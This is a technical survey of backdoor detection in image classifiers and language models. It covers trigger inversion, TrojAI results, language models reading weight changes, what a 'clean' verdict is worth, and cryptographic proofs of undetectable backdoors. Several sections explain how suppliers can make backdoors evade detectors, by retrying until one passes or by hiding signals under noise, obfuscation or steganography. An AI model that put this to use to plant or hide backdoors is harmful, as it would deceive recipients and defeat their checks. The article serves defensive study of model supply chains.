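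A(x) = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ,

and the search looks for the pattern and mask that minimise, over a set of clean images,

ℓ(t, f(A(x))) + λ‖m‖₁.

Here ℓ measures how far the output of the classifier *f* is from *t*, ‖m‖₁ is the total size of the mask, and λ sets how heavily the search penalises a large mask.

This gives one mask size per class. Neural Cleanse then takes the median size and the median distance from it (the median absolute deviation, or MAD), and flags the model if some class has a mask that is too small:

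(median − size) / (1.4826 × MAD) > 2.

The constant makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation when the sizes follow a bell curve. Suppose the median mask covers 60 pixels and the MAD is 10. A class with a 20-pixel mask scores 40/14.8, or 2.7, and the detector flags it. A backdoor whose smallest trigger covers 50 pixels scores 0.7 and passes, which is why the detector missed Hong and colleagues' larger patches.

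In *CBD*, Xiang, Xiong and Li (2023) tested Neural Cleanse, which detected 67.8% of backdoored image classifiers on average. It also flagged 20% of the clean models on two datasets and 40% on a third.

Other detectors never run the model. They compute statistics for each layer of weights, such as the mean, the extremes and the singular values, which describe how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. A classifier trained on models labelled clean or backdoored then uses these statistics to judge whether the model has a backdoor. The recipient therefore needs a collection of backdoored models, and has to hope that the supplier's attack resembles the attacks used to make them.

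In activation analysis, testers record how strongly neurons respond to various inputs and look for responses that stand out. They can also compare the model's weights with those of a trusted base model and look for changes that ordinary fine-tuning wouldn't make.

| Kind of detector | Trace it relies on | Does it need known backdoored models? |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger inversion | A small input change that forces one answer | No, but it assumes a form of trigger |
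| Weight statistics | Unusual numbers in the layers | Usually |
| Activation analysis | Unusual responses to some inputs | Only if it trains a classifier on labelled responses |
| Comparison with a base model | An unusual change in the weights | Not if clean fine-tunes serve as the comparison |

Some detectors also assume that the attacker poisoned the training data. Language models tend to memorise examples they have seen many times, so a detector can prompt the model to produce text at random and search it for poisoned examples. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, tried this on two backdoored copies of the same model. The probe recovered the attacker's target phrase in 31 of 39 outputs from the copy trained on poisoned data, but found neither trigger nor target in 39 outputs from a copy with directly edited weights. Tanveer tested only one copy of each kind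 and doesn't claim that edited models never leak their triggers or targets. Still, a recipient can't assume there are any poisoned examples to find, because the supplier may have edited the weights directly.

### The TrojAI tests

TrojAI, a programme begun in 2020 by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, tested detectors on a far larger scale. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), covers 19,264 trained models, about half of them with trojans, the programme's term for backdoors. The models ranged from malware classifiers with a few small layers to language models with 9 billion parameters.

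The testers planted most of these trojans by poisoning. The trigger in image models was a coloured polygon or a filter over the whole picture, and some triggers worked only on one class of object, in one position or in one colour. Text triggers were words or short phrases. Some agents learned to cross a grid containing lava, and the testers changed their reward so that a cross of five lava squares made them walk into the lava. The testers left out architectural backdoors because they reasoned that a buyer could check the architecture directly.

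Research teams received a labelled set of models to learn from and submitted their detectors as sealed programs. NIST ran the detectors without a network connection on hidden models, so nobody could examine a test model by hand. The AUC eventually became the main score. It is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen trojaned model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

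The table compares two methods that use only the weights against the best other result Reese and colleagues report for the same round. One method uses layer statistics. The other treats the weights themselves as features and looks for a weighted sum of them that separates clean from trojaned models.

| Round and task | Layer statistics | Weighted sum | Best other result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10: finding objects in images | – | 0.96 | 0.96 |
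| 11: classifying images | – | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 13: finding objects, more varied triggers | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| 14: crossing a simple lava grid | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15: answering questions about a text | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 16: crossing a random lava grid | 0.95 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

A single weighted sum did remarkably well in most rounds, partly because the testers fine-tuned many models from the same pretrained weights. Fine-tuning changes those weights only slightly, so subtracting the originals leaves little besides the change the detector is looking for. The method did worse on models trained from different random starting points, whose neurons end up in different orders. It scored 0.54 on one outside set of digit classifiers. Sorting the weights by size, so that their order no longer mattered, raised the score to 0.87.

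The scores also measure only how well detectors find strong backdoors. To enter the question-answering round, a trojaned model had to score above 0.75 both on normal questions and on giving the attacker's answer when the trigger was present. The first language-model round required every trigger to work more than 95% of the time.

### How well the detectors carried over

Reese and colleagues later ran the submitted detectors on models they had rejected because the backdoor was too unreliable. In the question-answering round this made little difference, with a median fall in AUC of under 0.05. In the language-model round, four teams had scored a perfect 1.0 on the official test, but their results varied widely on twelve models with weaker backdoors, and the worst was roughly as good as guessing.

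The perfect scores are less impressive because that round's hidden test had only twelve models and the triggers were easy to expose. For example, a model trained on the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer" would complete the phrase when prompted with "mercury". The testers later switched to subtler behaviour, such as a correct answer that drifts into an advertisement for a fictional product.

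Detectors sometimes worked well on triggers that were not in their training set. In one controlled experiment, the weighted-sum method reached an AUC of up to 0.99 on such a trigger, though the models were small image classifiers and the method had been trained on models with the same architecture. Across the programme, detectors readily overfitted to the models they were trained on or to peculiarities of a round. Many still worked when the architecture changed but were very sensitive to the learning rate, the length of training and the type of trigger. Adapting a technique from images to text took a lot of new work.

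False alarms remained a problem, in part because clean models contain "natural trojans", accidental associations that an attacker can exploit like a planted trigger. For example, a network trained on images in which cows usually stand on grass may treat grass as a sign of a cow. A detector that flags this association has found a real weakness, but the finding isn't evidence that the supplier tampered with the model.

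Reese and colleagues concluded that trigger inversion was arguably the most successful approach, especially as models grew, and that weight analysis was fast but weakened on large models. They describe large language models as an unsolved problem that makes traditional detection "obsolete and computationally infeasible". This is stronger than their own results support, because some detectors did work on language models, though only on small sets with simple triggers. The programme didn't test the larger frontier models or agents built on language models. It advises organisations to combine detection with checks on where models come from, input filtering and continued monitoring.

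### Scanning language models in late 2026

In November 2026, researchers tried several new detectors on language models. Tanveer studied backdoor insertion in eighteen saved models (checkpoints) and separately built a "blind" scanner, which needs neither the trigger nor a clean copy of the model. The scanner inserts rare and special tokens (the words and fragments a model reads) into ordinary prompts and measures whether the neurons respond unusually. It then searches the model's replies for dangerous actions, such as a request to start a program or download a file, without carrying them out. Its verdict is "backdoored", "suspicious" or "clean".

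Tanveer tested the scanner on 22 models, separate from the insertion study. It labelled four of the five backdoored models "backdoored", and labelled the fifth "suspicious" along with all 17 clean models. It never labelled a clean model "backdoored", but it didn't clear any either, because rare tokens produce unusual activations in clean models too. Tanveer had refined the scanner's rules on these models, so the results may be better than they would be on new ones.

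Comparing a model with its base model gave a clearer but still ambiguous signal. In one backdoored model, only about 0.0002% of the parameters had changed, and its preferred next token matched the original's at every position on eight test prompts. But the largest change to a row of its weights was 226 standard deviations above the average. The same kind of score was 14.6 for a model fine-tuned on poisoned data and 14.1 for one fine-tuned harmlessly. A large change shows that somebody edited the model, which a recipient of a fine-tuned model already knows, but it doesn't show whether the edit was harmful.

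### Reading the change in words

The recipient of a fine-tune needs to know whether the supplier made a change nobody asked for. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, made checking for such changes a task for another language model. The recipient has a trusted base model, a fine-tuned update of it, and a brief stating what the update should do. Bulut's backdoored updates write code for web requests. When a secret phrase appears in the task, the code sends the request to a different address, for instance one ending in ".invalid" instead of ".test".

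A script summarises the weight change on one page, without running any text through either model. A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score before it writes the next one, and the script converts parts of the weight change into scores of the same kind. One of its two tables starts from *e*, the list of numbers that represents a token. The script feeds *e* through the last feed-forward block of the base model and of the update, and scores the difference. Leaving out some rescaling,

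scores = E · [MLP_update(e) − MLP_base(e)],

where *E* is the matrix that turns the model's internal state into token scores. The page lists the five tokens that gain most, and how many of 22 clean fine-tunes show the same gain. In one backdoored update, the row for "test" had "invalid" at the top, and no clean fine-tune did. The other table covers every layer but only the main directions of change.

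GPT-6 Astra then read the page, the brief and six ordinary coding tasks, and estimated the probability of an unrequested change that mattered for security. Bulut counted any estimate above 50% as a flag. The models were fine-tunes of Gemma 3 270M, a very small language model.

| Update | Flagged |
|---|---|
| Clean | 7 of 320 |
| Main backdoor | 40 of 47 |
| Redirect to an ending not used in designing the page | 14 of 16 |
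| Redirect to a look-alike address | 11 of 16 |
| Extra request to another address | 6 of 15 |
| One character of the address changed | 0 of 12 |
| Harmful changes proposed by another language model | 2 of 16 |
| Main backdoor in an adapter | 0 of 48 |

Astra described the change correctly in all 40 successful detections of the main backdoor. It flagged none of the 47 backdoored updates when Bulut removed the revealing rows from the page, and one of the 47 when the brief permitted the redirect. This is good evidence that the verdicts depended on the weight change and on what the recipient had asked for.

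It is weaker evidence for using a language model as the reader. A short script that looked for a new word in an address also caught 40 of the 47 backdoored updates, although it flagged 26 clean updates and Astra flagged seven. Over the full set of comparisons, Astra's advantage wasn't statistically significant. Running the models was at least as effective as reading the weight page and took only twelve runs. When Astra read a list of the tokens that the update made more likely on the six example tasks, it caught 46 of 47 backdoored updates and 41 of 48 backdoored adapters. The weight page failed on the adapters because they left the last feed-forward block unchanged, so one of the page's tables was empty.

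In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) let language models inspect the weights and run the supplied model. They tested them on 114 models with a few neurons edited to plant a backdoor and 103 unedited public models. GPT-6 Astra flagged 73% of the edited models and 1% of the unedited ones, and gave no verdict on the rest. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 56% of the edited models and 2% of the unedited ones, and judged 47 edited models and 96 unedited ones to be clean. A conventional detector built from clues that the language models had found caught 91% of the edited models and falsely flagged 10% of the unedited ones.

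### What a "clean" verdict is worth

A detection rate is the chance that a bad model gets flagged. The recipient wants a different number, the chance that a model is bad given that the detector has cleared it. That also depends on how common bad models are. If *p* is the share of bad models, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the chance that a cleared model is bad is

p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

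In Bulut's results for the main backdoor, *d* is 40/47, or 85%, and *f* is 7/320, or 2.2%. If 1% of updates are bad, then 10,000 updates include 100 bad ones, of which the detector catches 85 and misses 15. It also flags 217 of the 9,900 clean updates and clears the other 9,683. So 15 of the 9,698 cleared updates are bad, or about 1 in 650, and 85 of the 302 flagged updates are bad, or 28%.

| Share of updates that are bad | Chance that a cleared update is bad | Chance that a flagged update is bad |
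|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13% | 97% |
| 1% | 0.15% | 28% |
| 0.1% | 0.015% | 4% |

The top row resembles a laboratory test set, where half the models are backdoored. In the 0.1% row, 24 of every 25 alarms are false. Nobody knows which row describes the real world. Reese and colleagues report that TrojAI's detectors found no coordinated attacks on widely used systems when run on models from public repositories, but those detectors can miss backdoors.

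A recipient who doesn't know *p* can still work out how much a verdict should change their mind. A clean verdict divides the odds that a model is bad by (1 − f)/(1 − d), which here is 6.6. This factor depends heavily on the miss rate, 1 − d, and very little on the false-alarm rate, f. Bulut's 95% interval for the detection rate runs from 73% to 96%, which would put the factor between about 4 and 24. For Claude Opus 5.5 in Zeng and colleagues' test, the factor is only 2.3, because the model cleared so many edited models.

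The factor by which a clean verdict lowers the odds of a backdoor also depends on the kind of backdoor. Bulut's detector caught 2 of the 16 harmful changes that another language model proposed, so a clean verdict divides the odds of such a change by only 1.1. It never caught the one-character change, so a clean verdict doesn't lower the odds of that one at all.

### When the supplier knows the detector

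The sum treats *d* as a fixed property of the detector, like the sensitivity of a medical test. But a malicious supplier can run the detector before delivering the model and keep trying until a backdoored version passes.

A detector that catches 85% of backdoored updates misses about one in seven, so a supplier whose attempts are independent would need about seven on average to get one through. Bulut made and checked 1,520 fine-tunes in 38.5 hours on a single workstation, or about a minute and a half each, so seven attempts would take about ten minutes. When Bulut had 31 pages reviewed a second time, every verdict was the same, so a supplier who can reproduce the recipient's check could expect an update that passes once to pass again.

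Every backdoored model that such a supplier delivers has already passed, so the detection rate for those models is zero. With *d* = 0 and 1% of updates bad, the formula gives a 1.02% chance that a cleared update is bad, so the recipient has learned nothing from the verdict. If only half of malicious suppliers deliver only backdoored models that have already passed, a clean verdict divides the odds that an update is bad by 1.7 instead of 6.6.

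This calculation assumes an attacker who only retries. A more capable attacker would design the backdoor around the detector, as Hong and colleagues did with their edited weights. Bulut says the study didn't test an attacker who knew the method.

A recipient can make it harder for a supplier to design a backdoor that evades detection by keeping the detector secret or running several. Reese and colleagues found that combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining detectors from one team, though the benefit was less consistent on models held back for a final check. But most detectors are public, and a supplier can test a backdoor against all of those. Even a secret detector may not help, because under standard cryptographic assumptions some backdoors escape every efficient test.

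### What CBD certifies

The supplier's advantage would shrink if a detector came with a proof that certain backdoors must set it off. Xiang and colleagues' CBD was the first detector to offer one. It applies to image classifiers and allows the attacker full control of training. Its statistic measures whether one class dominates the neighbourhood of ordinary images. The recipient takes one correctly classified image *x*ₖ from each of the *K* classes, adds random noise ε with standard deviation σ many times over, and records the answers. The statistic is

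s = maxⱼ (1/K) Σₖ Pr[f(xₖ + ε) = j].

In a clean classifier, noisy images mostly keep their own classes, so each class gets about 1/K of the predictions. If a small trigger makes the classifier assign every image to class *t*, and still works under noise, the classifier must also assign *t* to images close to a triggered image. Because the trigger is small, the original image is close to the triggered one, so adding noise to each *x*ₖ produces *t* unusually often and raises *s*.

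To decide how high is too high, the recipient takes a small set of their own data, trains a number of clean models on it with the same architecture as the supplied one, computes *s* for each, and sets an alarm threshold *s*\* from the results. Let Δ now stand for the size of the largest change that the trigger makes to any of the chosen images, and π for the lowest probability, across those images, that the trigger still works under noise. The theorem guarantees an alarm whenever

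Δ < σ [Φ⁻¹(1 − s\*) − Φ⁻¹(1 − π)],

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard bell curve's cumulative distribution. With σ = 1, *s*\* = 0.4 and π = 0.9, the right-hand side is 1.53. If the trigger survives noise only half the time, the limit falls to 0.25, and if π is no higher than *s*\* the guarantee covers nothing.

The recipient doesn't know the trigger, so they can't know its Δ and π. But if CBD raises no alarm, they can conclude that the model has no trigger satisfying the inequality on the chosen images, subject to a small error from estimating *s* with a finite number of noisy copies. This holds however the supplier set the weights, even if the supplier knows exactly how CBD works.

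For random triggers with a size of at most 0.75, the certificate covered 98% of attacks on the German traffic-sign and CIFAR-10 classifiers, 84% on house numbers and 40% on a harder set of photographs. These triggers are very small changes, since turning a 4 × 4 block of a greyscale image from black to white is a change of size 4 if brightness runs from 0 to 1. For BadNets-style square patches, at the same setting of CBD, the certificate covered only 15% of attacks on traffic signs and 25% on CIFAR-10. CBD detected 90% and 75% of these attacks, but the recipient had no guarantee in advance for most of the attacks it detected.

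The certificate also comes with a limit on the false-alarm rate. This limit assumes that *s* tends to be higher for the recipient's own models, which are trained on little data, than for clean models trained on more. Xiang and colleagues' measurements support this assumption. At their most sensitive setting, the recipient ignores the highest fifth of the scores from their own models, and the limit approaches 24% as the number of these models grows. The measured false-alarm rate for CIFAR-10 in the patch tests was 25%. At the strictest setting there were no false alarms, but the certified share of patch attacks fell to 5% on both traffic signs and CIFAR-10.

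The certificate does not cover large changes, including many visible patches, or triggers that noise easily disrupts, such as WaNet's slight warping of the image. It also does not cover triggers that work on only one class of object, as some of TrojAI's did, because π is the lowest value over all classes. Xiang and colleagues exclude backdoors with several triggers or target classes.

They hope that defences can eventually cover every trigger, with detection catching the strong ones and other methods disabling the weak ones. Noise did disable WaNet with little loss of ordinary accuracy. But a supplier can avoid both defences with a large, robust trigger, such as a conspicuous sticker on a road sign.

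## The cryptographic limits of inspecting weights

For some kinds of model, cryptography gives reasons to doubt that future detectors will catch the backdoors today's detectors miss. Four papers published between 2022 and 2026 prove that a supplier can plant backdoors in such models that defeat every test in a large class, including tests nobody has invented yet. Each proof compares backdoored models with a particular kind of honest model, and what the result means for a recipient depends largely on which kind.

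### Undetectability as a game

The definition is a guessing game. Fix a clean reference, which is a distribution of honest models. A referee tosses a fair coin, then hands the tester either a model drawn from the clean reference or one that the supplier has backdoored. The tester knows how the attack works but not the supplier's secret random choices, and must say which kind of model it is. The tester's advantage is

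Adv = |2 · Pr[correct guess] − 1|.

Blind guessing has an advantage of 0 and a perfect test has an advantage of 1. Because the coin is fair, the advantage equals |d − f|, the gap between the detection rate d and the false-alarm rate f. When the advantage is small, a clean verdict is usually very weak evidence that the model has no backdoor. If a test flags 32% of backdoored models and 20% of clean ones, its advantage is 0.12, and a clean verdict divides the odds of a backdoor by 0.80/0.68, or about 1.2.

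The game comes in several versions. A black-box tester, unlike a white-box one, can only run the model on inputs of their choice. Computational undetectability covers efficient testers, whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. Statistical undetectability covers all testers, however much computing power they have. In that case the best possible advantage is the total variation distance between the two distributions of models,

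TV(P, Q) = ½ ∫ |p(M) − q(M)| dM,

where p and q are the densities of the honest and the backdoored models.

The proofs also differ in how small they make the advantage. Cryptographers usually want it to be negligible, as in Choi and Wu's definition of passing every efficient test. A weaker guarantee, written o(1), requires only that the advantage tend to zero as the models grow, perhaps very slowly.

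### Signatures and tampered random numbers

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) introduced these definitions. It describes a hypothetical bank that hires a company to train a loan classifier. The company could then charge customers to tell them which insignificant digits of an application to change so that the bank approves the loan.

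"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves a black-box theorem that applies to any classifier. The proof uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. Roughly, the backdoored model checks whether a small part of each input is a valid signature on the rest. If it is, the model gives the supplier's chosen answer, and otherwise it answers as the original would. Finding an input on which the two models differ would require forging a signature, so if secure signatures exist, efficient black-box testing can't find such an input.

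This backdoor is also non-replicable, meaning that seeing many triggers doesn't help anyone make a new one. Kaneko proved that label poisoning can't create this asymmetry. Goldwasser and colleagues also show that the backdoor can survive further training by gradient descent.

A recipient who has the weights is better placed to detect the backdoor than one who can only query the model, because the signature check has to be somewhere in the network. They couldn't extract the secret key, but finding the check would be reason enough to reject the model.

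The white-box results cover far fewer models. One concerns random Fourier features, a method that passes the input through many randomly chosen waves and trains only the weights that combine the results. The supplier uses the agreed data and algorithm but draws the random numbers from a distribution with a faint regularity along a secret direction. Distinguishing these numbers from honestly drawn ones requires solving the continuous learning with errors (CLWE) problem. Cryptographers have proved that CLWE is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

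The proof reduces CLWE to the problem of detecting the backdoor. Suppose an efficient tester could recognise the backdoored models. Anyone with a suspicious set of random numbers could then run the public training procedure on them, give the resulting model to the tester, and learn whether the numbers were honestly generated, which would solve CLWE. If CLWE is hard, no such tester exists, even when the supplier reveals the random numbers along with the model. A similar result covers networks with one hidden layer of random neurons, assuming that sparse PCA, a problem described below, is hard.

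*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports that people without the key to the CLWE backdoor can efficiently produce stronger adversarial examples than the key's holder can. This attack must work about equally well on honest models of the same kind, since otherwise it could be used to tell them apart from backdoored ones. The tampering is still undetectable, but the key gives the supplier no exclusive power.

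Goldwasser and colleagues also conclude that undetectable backdoors are an obstacle to certifying robustness. Suppose a training method produced classifiers with no adversarial examples, and a supplier planted an undetectable backdoor in one. Every input to the backdoored classifier would have an adversarial example, but no efficient test could distinguish that classifier from a robust one. An efficient procedure that never wrongly certified a classifier as robust would therefore have to reject almost all honestly trained classifiers too. This obstacle is separate from the worst-case difficulty of verifying networks.

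### Backdoors in obfuscated networks

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extends white-box undetectability to networks trained by any method, provided that honest suppliers obfuscate their models before release. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it does the same thing with comparable computing resources, but its code is very hard to understand. A company might obfuscate a model to protect trade secrets or private training data.

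The theorem uses a strong form called indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs of the same size give the same output on every input and one of them is obfuscated, no efficient test can determine which one it was. If this kind of obfuscation and one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to reverse) both exist, a supplier can give any obfuscated network a backdoor that is white-box undetectable and non-replicable.

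Obfuscation can hide a check like the one in the signature construction. Suppose the supplier first adds a check that can never succeed, because no input can produce the value it requires. The network still behaves exactly as before, so obfuscation hides the addition. The supplier then replaces the impossible value with one it can produce, which creates a working backdoor. If both values look random to every efficient test, no efficient test can detect the replacement either.

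Kalavasis and colleagues extend the idea to language models. Text has no insignificant digits in which to hide a key, so they assume a steganographic function, which hides messages in ordinary-looking text.

The theorem compares backdoored models with honest models that have also been obfuscated. Networks on public repositories aren't normally obfuscated, and a recipient could insist on one that isn't. Kalavasis and colleagues describe their constructions as purely theoretical, and Bogdanov and colleagues call backdoors of this kind far from practical. The theorem gives recipients a good reason to refuse obfuscated weights from a supplier they don't trust, but it doesn't establish that an ordinary language model can contain an undetectable backdoor.

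### Hiding a signal under noise in a pre-trained classifier

In May 2026, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues brought the idea closer to models that people use with *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*. Their attack targets already trained image classifiers, including convolutional networks and Vision Transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. It changes only the fully connected layers at the end of the network.

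No one can write down the distribution of weights that ordinary training produces, so the authors built their own clean reference by adding random noise to a trusted model. Let *w* be the column of weights leading into one neuron. The two versions of that column are

clean reference: w + η
backdoored: w + η + ξs.

Here η is noise with variance τ² in every coordinate, *s* is a secret direction and ξ is a random number with variance σ². In a layer with *d* inputs, *s* has *k* ≤ √*d* nonzero coordinates. The trigger is a faint pattern over the whole image that makes the earlier layers produce a signal along *s*. The altered columns carry this signal to the supplier's chosen class.

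Telling the two versions apart is a case of sparse PCA detection. The tester gets *t* samples, each a list of *d* numbers, and must say whether they are pure noise or vary slightly more along some unknown direction with *k* nonzero coordinates. The theorem says that no efficient tester has more than an o(1) advantage if this problem is hard and, in every altered layer,

σ²/τ² = o( k √(log d / t) ),

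where *t* is now the number of altered columns. The proof turns sparse PCA samples into a model by multiplying them by τ and adding them to the original columns. Pure noise gives exactly the clean reference, and noise with a hidden direction gives exactly the backdoored version. A tester who could tell the models apart could therefore solve sparse PCA, even if they already knew the original weights.

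The table shows results averaged over ten runs for each combination of network and dataset. GTSRB is the dataset of German traffic signs used in several earlier experiments, and ResNet-18 is a standard 18-layer convolutional network.

| Data and network | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional network | 80.2% | 74.1% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 86.8% | 78.3% | 93.5% |
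| CIFAR-10, Vision Transformer | 97.5% | 97.3% | 99.6% |
| SVHN, small convolutional network | 91.1% | 85.2% | 75.5% |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 94.3% | 85.2% | 80.4% |
| SVHN, Vision Transformer | 96.9% | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| GTSRB, small convolutional network | 88.7% | 80.8% | 75.0% |
| GTSRB, ResNet-18 | 94.4% | 87.4% | 60.8% |
| GTSRB, Vision Transformer | 98.0% | 97.6% | 70.8% |

The attack worked more than 93% of the time on CIFAR-10 but was less reliable on the other two datasets. Choudhary and colleagues summarise the accuracy loss as 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points, though their detailed results range from 0.2 to 9.1.

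They then tested three detectors on ten backdoored models and ten noised originals for each combination. The mean advantage was 0.14 for Neural Cleanse, 0.01 for FeatureRE and 0.21 for UNICORN, or 0.12 overall. FeatureRE mostly flagged every model or none. UNICORN reached 0.50 in two of the nine combinations but did much worse in most of the others. Random guessing would also tend to score above zero, because there were so few models and the advantage was counted as positive even when a detector flagged more clean models than backdoored ones. An average of 0.12 is therefore weak evidence that the detectors detected anything. But all three work by reconstructing triggers, so the experiment doesn't show how well methods that inspect the weights would do.

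After 20 passes of fine-tuning on a few hundred clean images, the attack still worked over 99% of the time on two of the CIFAR-10 networks, but its success rate against ResNet-18 on SVHN fell to 3.1%.

### The tested models lie outside the theorem

The theorem guarantees undetectability when the planted signal is weak relative to the noise, but the signal in the experiments was very strong. For ResNet-18, *d* is 512 and *k* is 22. With ten altered columns (*t* = 10), k√(log d / t) is about 0.8*k*, and the theorem requires the ratio σ²/τ² to be much smaller than that. Choudhary and colleagues used ratios between 419*k* and 1,164*k* for ResNet-18, and the lowest ratio across all their networks was 128*k*. They call this compatible with the theorem because the ratio didn't grow faster than *k* across networks, but a condition on growth can't show that the planted signal is undetectable in a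 network of a given size.

These models are far outside the range the theorem covers. In one column of ResNet-18, the noise has an average squared length of 512τ². The planted part's is at least 419 × 22 × τ², or about 9,200τ², which is 18 times as much. A tester who knew the original weights and the noise level, as the game allows, could detect the backdoor just by measuring how far the columns had moved from their original values.

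In the game, accuracy would also distinguish many of the backdoored models from the noised originals. Adding noise changed the originals' accuracy by at most 0.2 points, whereas backdooring ResNet-18 on SVHN lowered it by 9.1 points. A real recipient without the original might not know what accuracy to expect, and would see only a mediocre classifier.

Choudhary and colleagues prove a theorem about weak signals in very large layers, but their experiment uses strong signals in fairly small ones. Nobody has yet shown that an attack can be weak enough for the theorem to apply and still work on a real classifier.

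### Could a recipient refuse noised models?

Even where the theorem applies, it compares the backdoored model with the original plus noise. Choudhary and colleagues defend this by arguing that the noise is harmless. If the original classifies inputs by a wide enough margin, small changes to its weights can't change the answers, and in their tests the noised model agreed with the original on 97.17% to 99.97% of inputs. A detector meant to flag only backdoored models should therefore pass the noised ones, and by the theorem it would then have to pass nearly all the backdoored ones too.

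A recipient doesn't have to follow that rule and could instead refuse every noised model, backdoored or not. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it involves no comparison between the backdoored model and the original. Choudhary and colleagues say that an advantage against the noised model carries over to the original, since the two almost always give the same answers. That is reasonable for a detector that only runs the model, but not for one that examines the weights, because the noise is in the weights. Refusing noised models would also exclude few honest suppliers' models, as long as those suppliers have no particular reason to release noised ones.

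Recognising the noise is harder. A recipient with the original weights could see any change, but could also use the original instead. A recipient without them would need to know what untouched weights look like closely enough to notice a small random addition. Choudhary and colleagues didn't test whether recipients could do this. There may be clues, since on two of the data sets the attack added noise to only five of the ten columns in the small network's last layer, but a supplier could remove that clue by adding noise to all ten. If honest suppliers began adding noise for reasons of their own, the refusal rule would start to exclude useful models.

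### A backdoor that unlimited computing power barely reveals

In July 2026 Bogdanov and colleagues proved a different kind of result, about a backdoor that even a tester with unlimited computing power has little advantage in detecting. The backdoor doesn't let the supplier choose the label the model gives an input, but it does give the supplier colliding inputs, which are two different inputs that produce almost the same output. Such collisions could matter in a system that matches faces or filters known images by comparing a network's outputs.

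The theorem covers networks that meet three conditions:

- The first layer is a matrix of independent random numbers from a bell curve, with fewer outputs than inputs, and training never changes it.
- The later layers never shrink or stretch distances by too much.
- The inputs are whole numbers in a limited range, such as pixel values.

Let the first layer have *n* inputs and *m* outputs. The supplier holds a secret pattern *z*, a list of *n* plus and minus ones that this layer maps almost to zero. Adding *z* to any input *x* then hardly changes the output:

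A(x + z) = Ax + Az ≈ Ax.

The strength of the backdoor compares the supplier with everyone else. It is the smallest gap between outputs that an efficient outsider can achieve, divided by the largest gap that the supplier's own pairs leave. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the theorem gives

TV distance ≤ √(m/n)
strength ≥ 2^(n/m) / (β√(nm)),

where β measures how much the later layers distort distances. With 10,000 inputs and 100 outputs, the first expression is 0.1 and the second is about 10²⁷/β. Depth can use up much of that strength. With the standard setting of the activation function that Bogdanov and colleagues consider, each layer can multiply β by 100, so ten layers would bring the strength down to about 10⁷.

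A tester with unlimited computing power could find the key *z* by trying every pattern, but this would hardly reveal the tampering. Honest random matrices contain such patterns too, so finding one doesn't show that the supplier knew about it. The tampering supplier chooses the pattern before the matrix. This slightly favours matrices with many such patterns, because the probability of each matrix is proportional to the number it contains. Most of the proof shows that this number varies very little between honest matrices.

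Bogdanov and colleagues give a simple test that uses the small difference between tampered and untampered matrices. A tampered matrix has almost no length along *z*, so the sum of its squared entries tends to be slightly smaller than an untampered matrix's. The test's advantage is also of order √(m/n), so as the matrices grow, no other test can do better by more than logarithmic factors.

They demonstrated the backdoor on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. The first layer had 784 inputs and 256 outputs, so √(m/n) is 0.57. The theorem guarantees very little at this size. The sum-of-squares test alone would have an advantage of about 0.16, by the usual bell-curve approximation. Bogdanov and colleagues leave exact estimates for particular sizes to future work.

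They also tried to find collisions without the key. In matrices with 100 inputs and 10 to 30 outputs, the planted pattern gave an output of length about 10⁻¹⁰, while the shortest that three search methods found was 0.03. They acknowledge that the planted patterns were too strong for the statistical guarantee, but think efficient tests might still miss them. In small cases, a standard lattice algorithm called LLL could find a planted pattern if it was strong enough, meaning that its output was close enough to zero.

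The three conditions exclude most models in use. Ordinary image classifiers and language models train their first layer, and a classifier with ten possible answers usually has to compress its data again near the end, which the second condition forbids. For this reason, Bogdanov and colleagues built an embedding model, which turns a picture into a long list of numbers and leaves the labelling to a separate classifier. A recipient who wants a frozen random layer could also supply its random numbers themselves.

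### Where the hardness assumptions stand in late 2026

Much of this depends on problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently, and AI systems made unexpected progress on several hard problems in the autumn of 2026. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic both published refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns 3-SAT. In 3-SAT, the task is to find values of *n* true-or-false variables that satisfy a list of short conditions. The hypothesis was that every algorithm for this task needs time at least 2^(cn) in the worst case, for some fixed c above zero. The new algorithms take 2^(o(n)), so the exponent grows more slowly than *n*.

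None of the four backdoor papers relies on this hypothesis. Their backdoors require problems that can't be solved in polynomial time, and 2^(o(n)) can still be far larger than any polynomial. Whether 3-SAT has a polynomial-time algorithm is the P versus NP question, which remains open. The refutation does weaken the case for assuming that a hard problem of size *n* takes about 2^n steps, and anyone who chose the size of a backdoor or cipher on that basis has a smaller safety margin than they thought.

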